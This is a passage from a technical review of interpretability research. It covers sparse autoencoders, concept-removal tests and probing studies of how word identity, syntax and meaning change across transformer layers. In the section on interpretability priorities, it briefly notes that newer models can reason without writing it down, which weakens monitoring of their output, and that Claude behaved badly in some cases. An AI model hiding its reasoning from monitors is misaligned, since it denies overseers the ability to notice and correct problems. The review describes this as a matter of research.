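Across the 12 combinations of three datasets and four models, CLVQ-VAE caused the largest fall in five, clustering in three, the one-layer codebook in two and an autoencoder in two. The codebook did better with two layers than with one in nine of the 12, but several differences were tiny, such as 93.2% against 92.8%.

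The largest falls in accuracy are also hard to interpret. After the removal, accuracy for RoBERTa was only 5.9%, while guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The probe now gave the wrong answer almost every time, which losing the information about sentiment would not explain by itself.

### Do dictionaries find the model's own concepts?

The autoencoders did especially badly on the two decoder models, where removing their features reduced accuracy by at most 1.9% on any dataset. The test itself may be part of the reason. Garg and colleagues removed the directions that the autoencoder's encoder uses to detect a feature, not the ones its decoder uses to rebuild it. These can differ, so the test may have missed the directions that mattered.

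Other comparisons have been unfavourable to dictionary features too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on dictionary features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or noisy labels. The probes on dictionary features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for practical tasks that year.

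These results matter most for people who already know which concept they want to detect. When an autoencoder does worse than a probe on a known concept, this suggests that it discards or fails to isolate some of the information in the original vector. The autoencoder could still be useful for discovery, because it can help find concepts that nobody has labelled, whereas an ordinary probe needs labels.

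Instability is the more serious problem for discovering concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of features were shared between seeds for a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B. TopK autoencoders were less stable than ReLU ones. The features that differ might still be meaningful, since two dictionaries could each contain part of a larger set of concepts. If so, a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

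Changing the dictionary's size can also change the concepts it contains. Suppose a model represents "animal" as $(1, 0)$ and adds $(0, 1)$ for dogs, so "dog" is $(1, 1)$. A dictionary with one feature for each of these two directions represents "dog" with activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\alpha$. If the dictionary has room for a third feature that points directly at "dog", it can use a single activation of 1.41, and the penalty falls to $1.41\alpha$. The "animal" feature then stays inactive on dogs but still activates on cats and horses. Researchers call this feature absorption. A larger dictionary has room for more of these specific features, so the feature for a broad concept can have more exceptions.

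A good description of a feature doesn't solve this problem or prove that the feature comes from training. Autoencoders can also find features in transformers with random weights, and the usual average scores often don't show whether a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. An untrained model is an important control here, as it is for clusters, because the input text already has a lot of structure.

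*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentary on the field, describes disappointment that different teams had obtained different dictionaries for the same model, and that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

### A theory of what the directions mean

*Concept Component Analysis* attributes many of these problems to the lack of a theory connecting representations with concepts. Its method, ConCA, treats a representation as a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts' values and tries to undo this mixture.

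In an ordinary autoencoder, a value near zero means that a feature is inactive, but a log-probability near zero means near certainty. ConCA therefore exponentiates the logarithms and applies its sparsity penalty to the resulting probabilities. Suppose the text makes a verb's tense 98% likely to be past and 2% likely to be present. The natural logarithms are −0.02 for "past" and −3.91 for "present", so a penalty that pushed the logarithms towards zero would push "present" towards certainty too. ConCA's encoder does not use ReLU and is linear apart from a component, such as layer normalization or dropout, that limits overfitting.

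The paper tests 12 versions of ConCA on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. It compares the results with directions that linear probes find from pairs of texts differing in one concept, and also uses a classification task with 113 datasets. ConCA did better than the autoencoders it was compared with.

The theory depends on three conditions. First, the output tokens must be varied enough to span the representation space, which is easy to satisfy. Second, the text must determine the concepts almost completely. Third, knowing the next token must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. The second condition is doubtful for ambiguous language. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", a decoder processes "toronto" before the words that identify it as a team.

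The theorem describes only the last layer's output, the vector that the model multiplies by its output matrix to predict the next token. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the representation at an earlier layer, such as layer 10 of 40, is a mixture of the same kind. Even at the last layer, many different sets of concepts could produce the same representation. The theorem gives a clearer reason to search for concepts, but the method still relies on an assumption of sparsity to choose among these sets.

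### Concepts inside other concepts

Another response to feature absorption is to build hierarchy into the dictionary. Matryoshka autoencoders, some of which are on Neuronpedia, do this by training nested dictionaries. For example, the first few hundred features have to reconstruct the vector without the rest, as do the first few thousand, and so on. A small dictionary has no room for a separate feature for every animal, so its "animal" feature also has to cover dogs, and later features can add the details.

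This arrangement has some support in the geometry of models. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that the direction from a general concept to a more specific one should be at right angles to the general concept:

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

In the two-dimensional example, $v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{animal}} = (0, 1)$, so its dot product with $(1, 0)$ is zero. Making a word more dog-like then doesn't change how strongly it counts as an animal. They found support for this in Gemma and Llama 3 using more than 900 WordNet concepts, after rescaling the space so that dot products reflect relations of meaning.

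Choosing the number of clusters was a similar problem. Hierarchical methods can keep both broad and narrow concepts, so researchers don't have to choose one level of detail. But the evidence from WordNet concerns the meanings of nouns and verbs, and grammatical categories may be arranged differently.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Two of the groups that did most to develop sparse autoencoders have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to divide models into interpretable components and explain how they interact,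 but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to notice problems. Anthropic has also had to investigate what led Claude to behave badly in some cases.

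This is a decision about priorities, and Anthropic has not rejected sparse autoencoders. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them a valuable tool and included work on a version that averages over a turn of conversation. But Lindsey thinks translating a model's internal activity directly into text is more tractable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions in place of dictionary activations. One copy of the model turns a hidden representation into a description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the representation from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. In tests on Claude, the descriptions revealed traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context.

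The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a fluent description can still be wrong. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind as part of its model monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are also less suited than dictionaries to comparing layers, because a dictionary gives researchers a fixed set of features to count, while free text may describe the same information differently each time.

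## Does the order of layers hold in recent language models?

The order holds only in part. In most recent models, the identity of a word is easier to read from the lower layers than from the last one, as the BERT studies suggest. But inflection stays readable at almost every depth, and in some models word identity becomes harder to read in the middle layers and then easier again. Paraphrases have more similar representations in the middle layers than in the first ones, which also fits the order found in BERT, although shared wording still distorts similarity near the top. The evidence that syntax comes before meaning is the weakest, because few studies measure both in the same model.

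### Inflection and word identity

Li and Subramani probed for a word's lexeme, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, or grammatical form, which "walked" and "jumped" share. They used text in six languages (English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish) and represented each word by the vector of its last piece. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on English at five relative depths.

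| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Inflection | 93.4% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| | Lexeme | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Inflection | 94.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| | Lexeme | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Inflection | 93.6% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| | Lexeme | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
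| Qwen2.5 7B | Inflection | 91.5% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| | Lexeme | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |

Probe accuracy on inflection hardly changes with depth, so there is no layer where information about inflection first appears. One reason is that English spelling often shows inflection. The last token of a word usually contains its ending, so a probe can recognise many past-tense verbs by "-ed". The task therefore tests spelling as well as grammar. Forms spelled alike but with different functions, such as "walk" as an infinitive and as a present-tense verb, would help to separate the two, but Li and Subramani did not examine them.

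Accuracy at identifying words falls with depth, most steeply in the encoders. In DeBERTa, accuracy on lexemes falls from 91.4% to 30.9%. The drop is much smaller in the newer decoders.

Lexeme information sometimes increases over the early layers before it fades. For Russian, the lexeme probe's score on Qwen2.5 7B rises from 31.5% at the bottom to 96.0% a quarter of the way up, then falls to 69.6% at the top. For German, the scores are 48.0%, 94.2% and 65.1%. Tokenizers probably split many words in these languages, and at the bottom the last piece's vector contains nothing about the pieces before it. Attention has to combine the pieces before the vector can identify the whole word, so even the surface form of a split word takes several layers to build.

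A linear probe's score can also fall while the word is still encoded in the vectors. Halfway through Qwen2.5 1.5B, a linear probe identified 61.0% of English lexemes and an MLP probe identified 90.1%. The MLP probe sometimes does worse than the linear probe, however, because it passes each vector through only 64 hidden units. On the last layer of GPT-2 Small, it scored 7.5%, against 53.0% for the linear probe.

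Training seems to cause much of the drop in lexeme accuracy in later layers. Li and Subramani probed earlier checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and found that inflection was already easy to decode from the earliest ones. Accuracy on lexemes was highest early in training and then declined, especially in the later layers.

### What near-zero selectivity means

Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Li and Subramani describe selectivity for lexemes as close to zero, although their English tables contain values of up to 0.18. The low selectivity for lexemes could be due to surface correlations in the data or to a control task that is too similar to the real one.

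The results for Chinese and Russian suggest that the control task affects the measured selectivity. Chinese words hardly change their form, so nearly every word form is its own lexeme, and the real labels are nearly equivalent to the random ones. A quarter of the way through the layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the linear probe identifies 98.3% of Chinese lexemes with a selectivity of 0.000. In Russian, where one lexeme can have many forms, selectivity in the same model reaches 0.22.

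This test can barely distinguish knowing a lexeme from recognising a word form, so the near-zero values don't show that models lack a representation of lexemes. The decline in accuracy is good evidence that word forms become harder to read from deeper layers, but it tells us little about where models begin to treat "walk" and "walked" as the same word. In Russian, selectivity is almost zero in the lowest layers and highest between the middle and three-quarters depth, so different forms of a word may become more alike there.

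High selectivity for inflection also needs careful interpretation. In Qwen2.5 7B, selectivity rises from 0.06 at the bottom of the model to 0.54 in the middle, while accuracy on the real task rises by only five points. Accuracy on the control task, which is real-task accuracy minus selectivity, falls from 85.6% to 42.8%. Most of the increase in selectivity therefore comes from random labels becoming harder to memorize.

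Li and Subramani mention two other reasons why lexemes could look weaker than inflection. A lexeme probe has to choose among far more labels, and most of the errors concern rare words.

### A steering test scored by a probe

They also tried to change a word's inflection by editing its vector. For example, to turn "jumped" into an "-ing" form, they added a steering vector based on the difference between the average "-ing" vector and the averages for other forms. In most models and layers, this changed the predicted form 98% to 100% of the time.

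But the prediction came from Li and Subramani's linear probe, not from the language model. Adding a steering vector $s$ changes a linear probe's score for a label by exactly $w \cdot s$, where $w$ holds the probe's weights for that label. If $s$ points from one category's average to another's and is long enough, it will change the answer of almost any linear probe that separates those categories. The result confirms that the categories lie in different directions. It doesn't show that the model would write "jumping", which they list among their limitations.

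### Shared words and shared meaning

If meaning replaced wording in the upper layers, two sentences with the same meaning should end up closer together than two sentences that merely share words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three texts:

- an anchor, such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
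- a paraphrase, in which "individuals" are "positioned close to" the table
- a distractor, which repeats the anchor but has "closed" instead of "open"

A layer succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest pair. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of anchors $a$, paraphrases $p$ and distractors $q$, the success rate at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(a,p,q)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,q),\, d_\ell(p,q)\}\big],$$

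where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The distance $d_\ell$ is measured after scaling each text's vector to length 1, so it depends only on the cosine similarity: $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$. Suppose the similarity is 0.80 between anchor and paraphrase, 0.95 between anchor and distractor, and 0.78 between paraphrase and distractor. The distances are 0.63, 0.32 and 0.66, so the layer fails. If the three distances came in random order, it would succeed a third of the time.

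Rizwan and colleagues ran 125,000 comparisons on CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts whose distractors mostly change a name. They also used 4,752 triplets from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions whose distractors change or swap objects, attributes or relations. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce text embeddings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding, which is based on Gemma 3.

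Shared wording caused errors at every depth. Later layers did better but still failed on many SugarCrepe++ examples. Models with and without instruction tuning performed almost identically up to about the middle layers, after which the tuned ones improved faster. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact but struggled with captions where only an attribute or relation had changed.

Averaging the token vectors to get one vector for the whole text usually worked better than using the last token's vector, particularly on CounterFact. With averaging, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, while with the last token it tended to level off there or rise slowly.

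BERTScore, a common way of scoring summaries, has the same weakness. It compares texts using vectors from a deep layer of DeBERTa. For each of 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases.

These results weaken the idea that late layers contain meaning instead of surface form. Meaning may still be present, since a vector can represent the difference between "open" and "closed" even if that difference has little effect on the distance between vectors. A probe trained to detect contradictions might find the difference easily.

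### The dip in the middle layers

Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the current token from its vector at each layer, using Wikipedia text. Accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest around the middle, somewhat higher in later layers, and lower again near the end.

Li and Subramani's lexeme probes provide some independent support. In English, accuracy falls until halfway through the layers and then partly recovers in Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5. In BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia it declines without recovering, so the dip isn't a general property of transformers. The recovery may also depend on the language, since Qwen2.5 7B shows it in English but not in Chinese, French, German or Russian, where accuracy keeps falling after the first quarter of the layers. Rizwan and colleagues used English data, so their results can't show whether the language matters.

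Scores on several semantic tasks also fell in the region where word identity is weakest. Rizwan and colleagues tested each layer's sentence vectors on part of MTEB, a standard collection of tasks for text embeddings. Scores for classification, pair classification, retrieval and semantic similarity rose at first, dropped about 40% to 60% of the way through the layers, and recovered towards the top. In the embedding models, these scores levelled off or rose slowly there instead of dropping. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the last. Reranking scores stayed almost flat, and clustering scores generally rose with depth.

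In a further test, linear probes on two versions of Gemma 3 12B classified words by sense, using the 1,000 most common senses in a labelled corpus. Accuracy again dipped in the middle layers and partly recovered, but the later layers never outperformed the early ones. This seems to be evidence against the idea that meaning comes last, but an early-layer probe could score well by identifying a word and predicting its most frequent sense. Testing only on words used in their less common senses would make that shortcut useless.

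Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the middle layers suppress surface form before they fully organise meaning. The dip roughly coincides with a low point in the entropy of the vectors, a measure of how varied they are, but that doesn't explain what the middle layers are doing. Their evidence against a smooth change from wording to meaning is stronger than their evidence for any particular explanation of the dip.

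### How context changes the best layer

In the word-sense test, each word came from a sentence. Giving a model a word by itself changes which layer looks best. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed five encoders and five decoders, the largest with 32 billion parameters, for 58 psycholinguistic properties of English words. These include how often a word occurs, the age at which people learn it, how concrete it is, and how pleasant it seems. Most of the values come from people's ratings or reaction times.

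They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging over 50 sentences from the web. With the word alone, selectivity peaked later and more sharply. With context, the profiles were flatter, and large parts of the network stayed within 80% to 90% of the best selectivity. Context also improved the results for every property. A study that used only isolated words could therefore conclude that information is clearly located in late layers when it is almost as easy to read across much of the model.

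With the vectors averaged over sentences, Tikhomirova and Wulff summarized each property by a center of mass, which resembles the center of gravity from the BERT studies but first subtracts the lowest selectivity in any layer:

$$\text{center of mass} = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell/L)(s_\ell - s_{\min})}{\sum_\ell (s_\ell - s_{\min})}.$$

If the selectivities are 0.60, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.58 at relative depths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, subtracting the lowest one from each gives weights of 0.02, 0.12, 0.08 and 0, and the center of mass is 0.57. The last layer gets no weight, even though its selectivity is only 0.12 below the highest.

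Frequency and other facts about a word's use had centers in earlier layers than concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning. The order was similar across models, with correlations above 0.30 for every pair and above 0.70 for some pairs of encoders and some pairs of decoders. This supports a shift from a word's use towards its meaning. But the profiles are flat, so the shift is one of emphasis and is compatible with the dictionary meanings that clustering found in the lowest layers. None of the 58 properties is syntactic, so the study doesn't test the middle step of the traditional order.

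Selectivity has a different meaning here because these probes predict numbers. Their score is $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions explain, which is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. For the control, Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the values between words, and $R^2$ fell to between −0.58 and −0.01. They tested the probes on new words, so memorizing the shuffled values couldn't help, and the control mainly measured how badly a probe overfits random values.

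Selectivity is a probe's $R^2$ minus its control score, so a negative control score raises it and can favour layers where probes overfit more. A layer with an $R^2$ of 0.60 and a control score of −0.30 gets a selectivity of 0.90, while one with 0.65 and −0.05 gets only 0.70. This matters most for encoders. The last fifth of their layers contains 7.4% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.7% by plain $R^2$. In decoders, the figure is below 1% by either measure, so the evidence that their final layers perform poorly is more secure.

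### Where 56 studies found syntax

The largest collection of evidence on syntax is the review by Graichen and colleagues. They searched Google Scholar and followed references from six earlier reviews, and found 636 candidate articles. After excluding encoder-decoder models, other kinds of network and articles without experiments on syntax, they kept 337 articles with 3,074 individual results. Of these articles, 56 used probes to find where syntactic information is easiest to read, and the most common answer was the middle layers.

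This supports the middle step of the order, but less strongly than 56 separate confirmations would. BERT alone accounts for 30% of all results in the database, so many of the studies may have measured the same model. The review also notes that the boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers is subjective and varies from study to study. For instance, layer 8 of the 12-layer BERT, where dependencies peak, could count as either.

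Most studies concern parts of speech, agreement, word order and sentence structure, which are easy to test with existing tools. Far fewer examine phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, such as negation or which noun a pronoun refers to. English is included in 91% of the articles, while many other languages appear in only a few.

Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though Graichen and colleagues warn that journals and conferences may favour positive results. The success rate varied little between phenomena, even though models handled some much better than others. On BLiMP, which tests whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve meaning. Successful probing is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles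 a construction.

The review favours an account in which representations change gradually with depth and different kinds of information overlap. Because it covers only syntax, it can't show that syntax comes before meaning.

### Syntax and meaning in the same model

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* makes this comparison directly in DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters. It uses paraphrases for meaning and, for syntax, about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The similarity score is 1 if the two sets of sentences have the same nearest neighbours and 0 if they are unrelated.

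With the vectors of the last six tokens joined end to end, syntactic similarity stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it dropped clearly only at the last layer. Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B showed the same general pattern. The paper describes this as partial confirmation of the traditional order, since meaning does become clearer later, although syntax does not peak in the middle layers.

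The high syntactic similarity in the early layers may not require any analysis of sentence structure. Static word vectors contain much part-of-speech information, so two sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence could look similar from the start. The paper points out that one such sequence can have two structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" describes the eating, but in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist. Testing which layers distinguish such structures would better show when a model analyzes how phrases fit together.

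The paraphrase result seems to conflict with the mid-depth dip, especially as both studies include a version of Gemma 3 12B. The results probably differ because the studies compared paraphrases with different sentences. DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases only had to be closer to each other than to other sentences in the data, while Rizwan and colleagues added a near-copy with a different meaning. Two paraphrases can be close together in a central layer even when the near-copy is closer still.

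A study from October 2026 separates word identity from grammatical class within the same vectors. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, chose words such as "walk" that occur as both nouns and verbs, and averaged each word's vectors within each class. They then split the average for word $i$ in class $c$ into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

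Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is what "walk" adds in both classes, $\beta(c)$ is what verbs have in common, and $\gamma(i,c)$ is what remains specific to "walk" as a verb. For example, suppose each vector is a single number: 5 for "walk" as a noun, 9 for "walk" as a verb, and 1 for "call" in either class. The overall average is 4, "walk" adds 3, and verbs add 1. These sum to 8, so the remaining 1 is specific to "walk" as a verb.

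They applied this to six decoders with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 78 words for part of speech and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. The table gives each part's share at the deepest layer, leaving out variation between individual contexts.

| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Combination | 10–24% | 5–9% |

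Word identity had the largest share throughout the models, which helps explain why shared words continue to affect similarity. The shares for class and combination both grew with depth. The combination's share started below 1%, as expected, because at layer 0 the model hasn't yet used the context that distinguishes the noun "walk" from the verb.

The combination also contains grammatical information. After removing the direction common to all verbs or all subjects, Houghton and colleagues could still predict the class from the rest with 80% to 94% accuracy in the largest model of each family. Some of what remains may be meaning, since the noun "book" and the verb "book" differ in more than grammar. If so, the models develop grammatical and word-specific distinctions over the same layers. That would be hard to reconcile with a separate syntactic stage that finishes before a semantic one begins.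 However, the study doesn't measure meaning separately, and its models are small.

A test of the full order would have to compare surface form, syntax and meaning in the same recent models, using sentences that change one of the three and keep the other two fixed. Even then, it would only show what information can be read from each layer, not whether the model uses it. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) found that probes often recover syntactic information that a model's answers don't reflect.

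## What stages of depth appear without any linguistic labels?

Without linguistic labels, a decoder divides most clearly into a few early layers that combine neighbouring tokens, a long middle stretch where representations become more abstract, and late layers that prepare the next-token prediction. This division fits the contrast that probing studies found between surface information and everything else, but it has no separate stage for syntax. The boundaries between stages depend on the measure used, and studies disagree about whether the middle layers contain a model's best representations.

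### Three measures and what their values mean

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, can also compare two layers of one model. Researchers run the same inputs through the model and put the vectors from the two layers in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean, they calculate

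$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is high if the two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains.

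Here are four words in three imaginary layers:

| Word | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| dogs | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| town | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| towns | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

Layer A separates animals from places and layer B separates singular from plural, so their CKA is 0. Layer C makes both distinctions, and its CKA with layer A is $16/(4 \times 5.66) = 0.71$. Doubling every number in layer A gives a layer whose CKA with the original is 1.

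Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbouring data points can differ. A coiled thread still has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and a crumpled sheet of paper still has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Researchers can estimate it by dividing each point's distance to its $2k$-th nearest neighbour by its distance to its $k$-th. If the points are spread evenly, this ratio is about $2^{1/d}$ for dimension $d$, which is 2 for the thread, 1.41 for the paper and 1.07 for ten dimensions.

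Prompt entropy measures how varied the token vectors within a single text are. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ has one row per token, then

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The entropy is 0 for four identical vectors and $\log 4 = 1.39$ for four vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. But the formula doesn't correct for length. If one of the four perpendicular vectors were 100 times as long as the others, the entropy would fall to about 0.003, even though the vectors would still be at right angles. The huge activations that Li and Subramani found in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B could lower the entropy in the same way.

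### A phase of high intrinsic dimension

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension in five 32-layer decoders. They represented each 20-token excerpt by its last token's vector. The vectors had 4,096 numbers each, but their intrinsic dimension was only on the order of 10.

In Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, the dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, the high phase came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller peak near the end.

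The main peak seems to depend on what the models learned about language. It was absent from untrained models and grew during Pythia's training. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the source texts, which kept their frequencies but destroyed sentence structure, the dimension stayed low in every layer.

They then trained probes on some of the SentEval tasks from the BERT studies. Accuracy on sentence length began to drop sharply at the start of the high-dimensional phase or shortly before it. Accuracy on word content also fell, but tended to recover after the peak in dimensionality. Accuracy on detecting swapped words, a syntactic task, and on two semantic tasks was generally at or near its best within the phase, and then mostly stayed level. In OPT, both the peak in dimensionality and these changes came later.

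The results support a move away from surface form, but they don't show that syntax becomes readable before meaning. They also don't show that high dimension causes the change, a question Cheng and colleagues leave to future experiments.

Models also tended to predict the next token better when the peak started earlier. The peak's starting layer had a correlation of 0.65 with the model's average surprisal at the next token. This correlation uses 15 combinations of model and text collection but only five models, so OPT's late peak may have a large influence on it. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) found that a layer's intrinsic dimension corresponds closely to how well that layer predicts people's brain responses to language.

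### Middle layers that outperform the last

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer on 32 English text-embedding tasks from the MTEB benchmark. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

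The best of two dozen layers will usually beat any one fixed layer by a little, so selection could explain part of a small gain. It is unlikely to explain all of a 16% gain.

Skean and colleagues connect the result with prompt entropy. In Pythia, entropy dips in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger models and deepens during training. They suggest that these layers discard irrelevant detail. An image model trained to predict patches in sequence showed the same dip and also performed best in its middle layers. In four image models with other training objectives, performance kept improving towards the last layer, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training on sequential prediction.

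However, BERT's entropy stays high across all layers, and its intermediate layers still outperform its last one, so middle layers can perform well without a dip in entropy. BERT's last layer may do worse simply because it is specialised for recovering masked tokens.

Pythia's middle layers have low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension. These findings are compatible because prompt entropy compares the tokens of one text, while Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across different texts. If every token's vector came to include information about the whole text, the vectors within a text would become more alike, but different texts could still differ in many ways.

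### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens shows which next token each layer would predict if the model stopped there. It applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate vector:

$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_\ell)).$$

This works reasonably well for GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, one example text produced no sensible predictions before layer 21.

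One reason the logit lens can miss a prediction in an early layer is that layers can represent the same information in different directions. Suppose an early layer uses the first component of its vector to represent "the next word is Paris", and the last layer uses the second. The output matrix reads the second component, so the logit lens misses the early layer's prediction.

The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer:

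$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Belrose and colleagues trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reproduce the model's final probabilities rather than the correct next token, which reduces the pressure on the lens to learn information the model lacks. Their lens also largely removed the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens, which was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the bias between the final predictions of the smallest Pythia model they compared and those of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model is 0.0068 bits.

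With the tuned lens, predictions usually approach the final answer gradually, improving at each layer, and do not suddenly settle at a common layer. Examples that take more training steps to learn tend to be classified correctly in later layers. A late change in the logit lens's output may therefore reflect a change in how the prediction is represented rather than a new prediction. However, a prediction is not necessarily settled at a layer just because the tuned lens's learned transformation can extract it there.

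### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and the last layers were also sensitive. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so some of the middle layers' operations may not depend on order.

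CKA also showed blocks of neighbouring layers with similar representations. Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements from 16 decoders and proposed four stages.

| Stage | What the layers seem to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention is mostly on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning in context | Probes for word meaning improve, but predictions stay uncertain |
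| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into possible next tokens | More neurons promote particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely tokens | More neurons suppress particular tokens |

The first stage has fairly direct support. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece. The first stage also fits the probing results for Russian and German, where a word's identity became much easier to read over the first quarter of Qwen2.5 7B's layers.

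The boundary between the second and third stages, around the middle of the model, is less well established. Deleting layers doesn't reveal it, because the model is robust to deletions on both sides of it. Lad and colleagues place it where the logit lens's predictions become more certain and neurons that promote particular tokens begin to appear. But both methods rely on the output matrix. If earlier layers represent predictions in other directions, both would miss them, and the third stage would seem to start too late. Repeating the analysis with the tuned lens would help test this.

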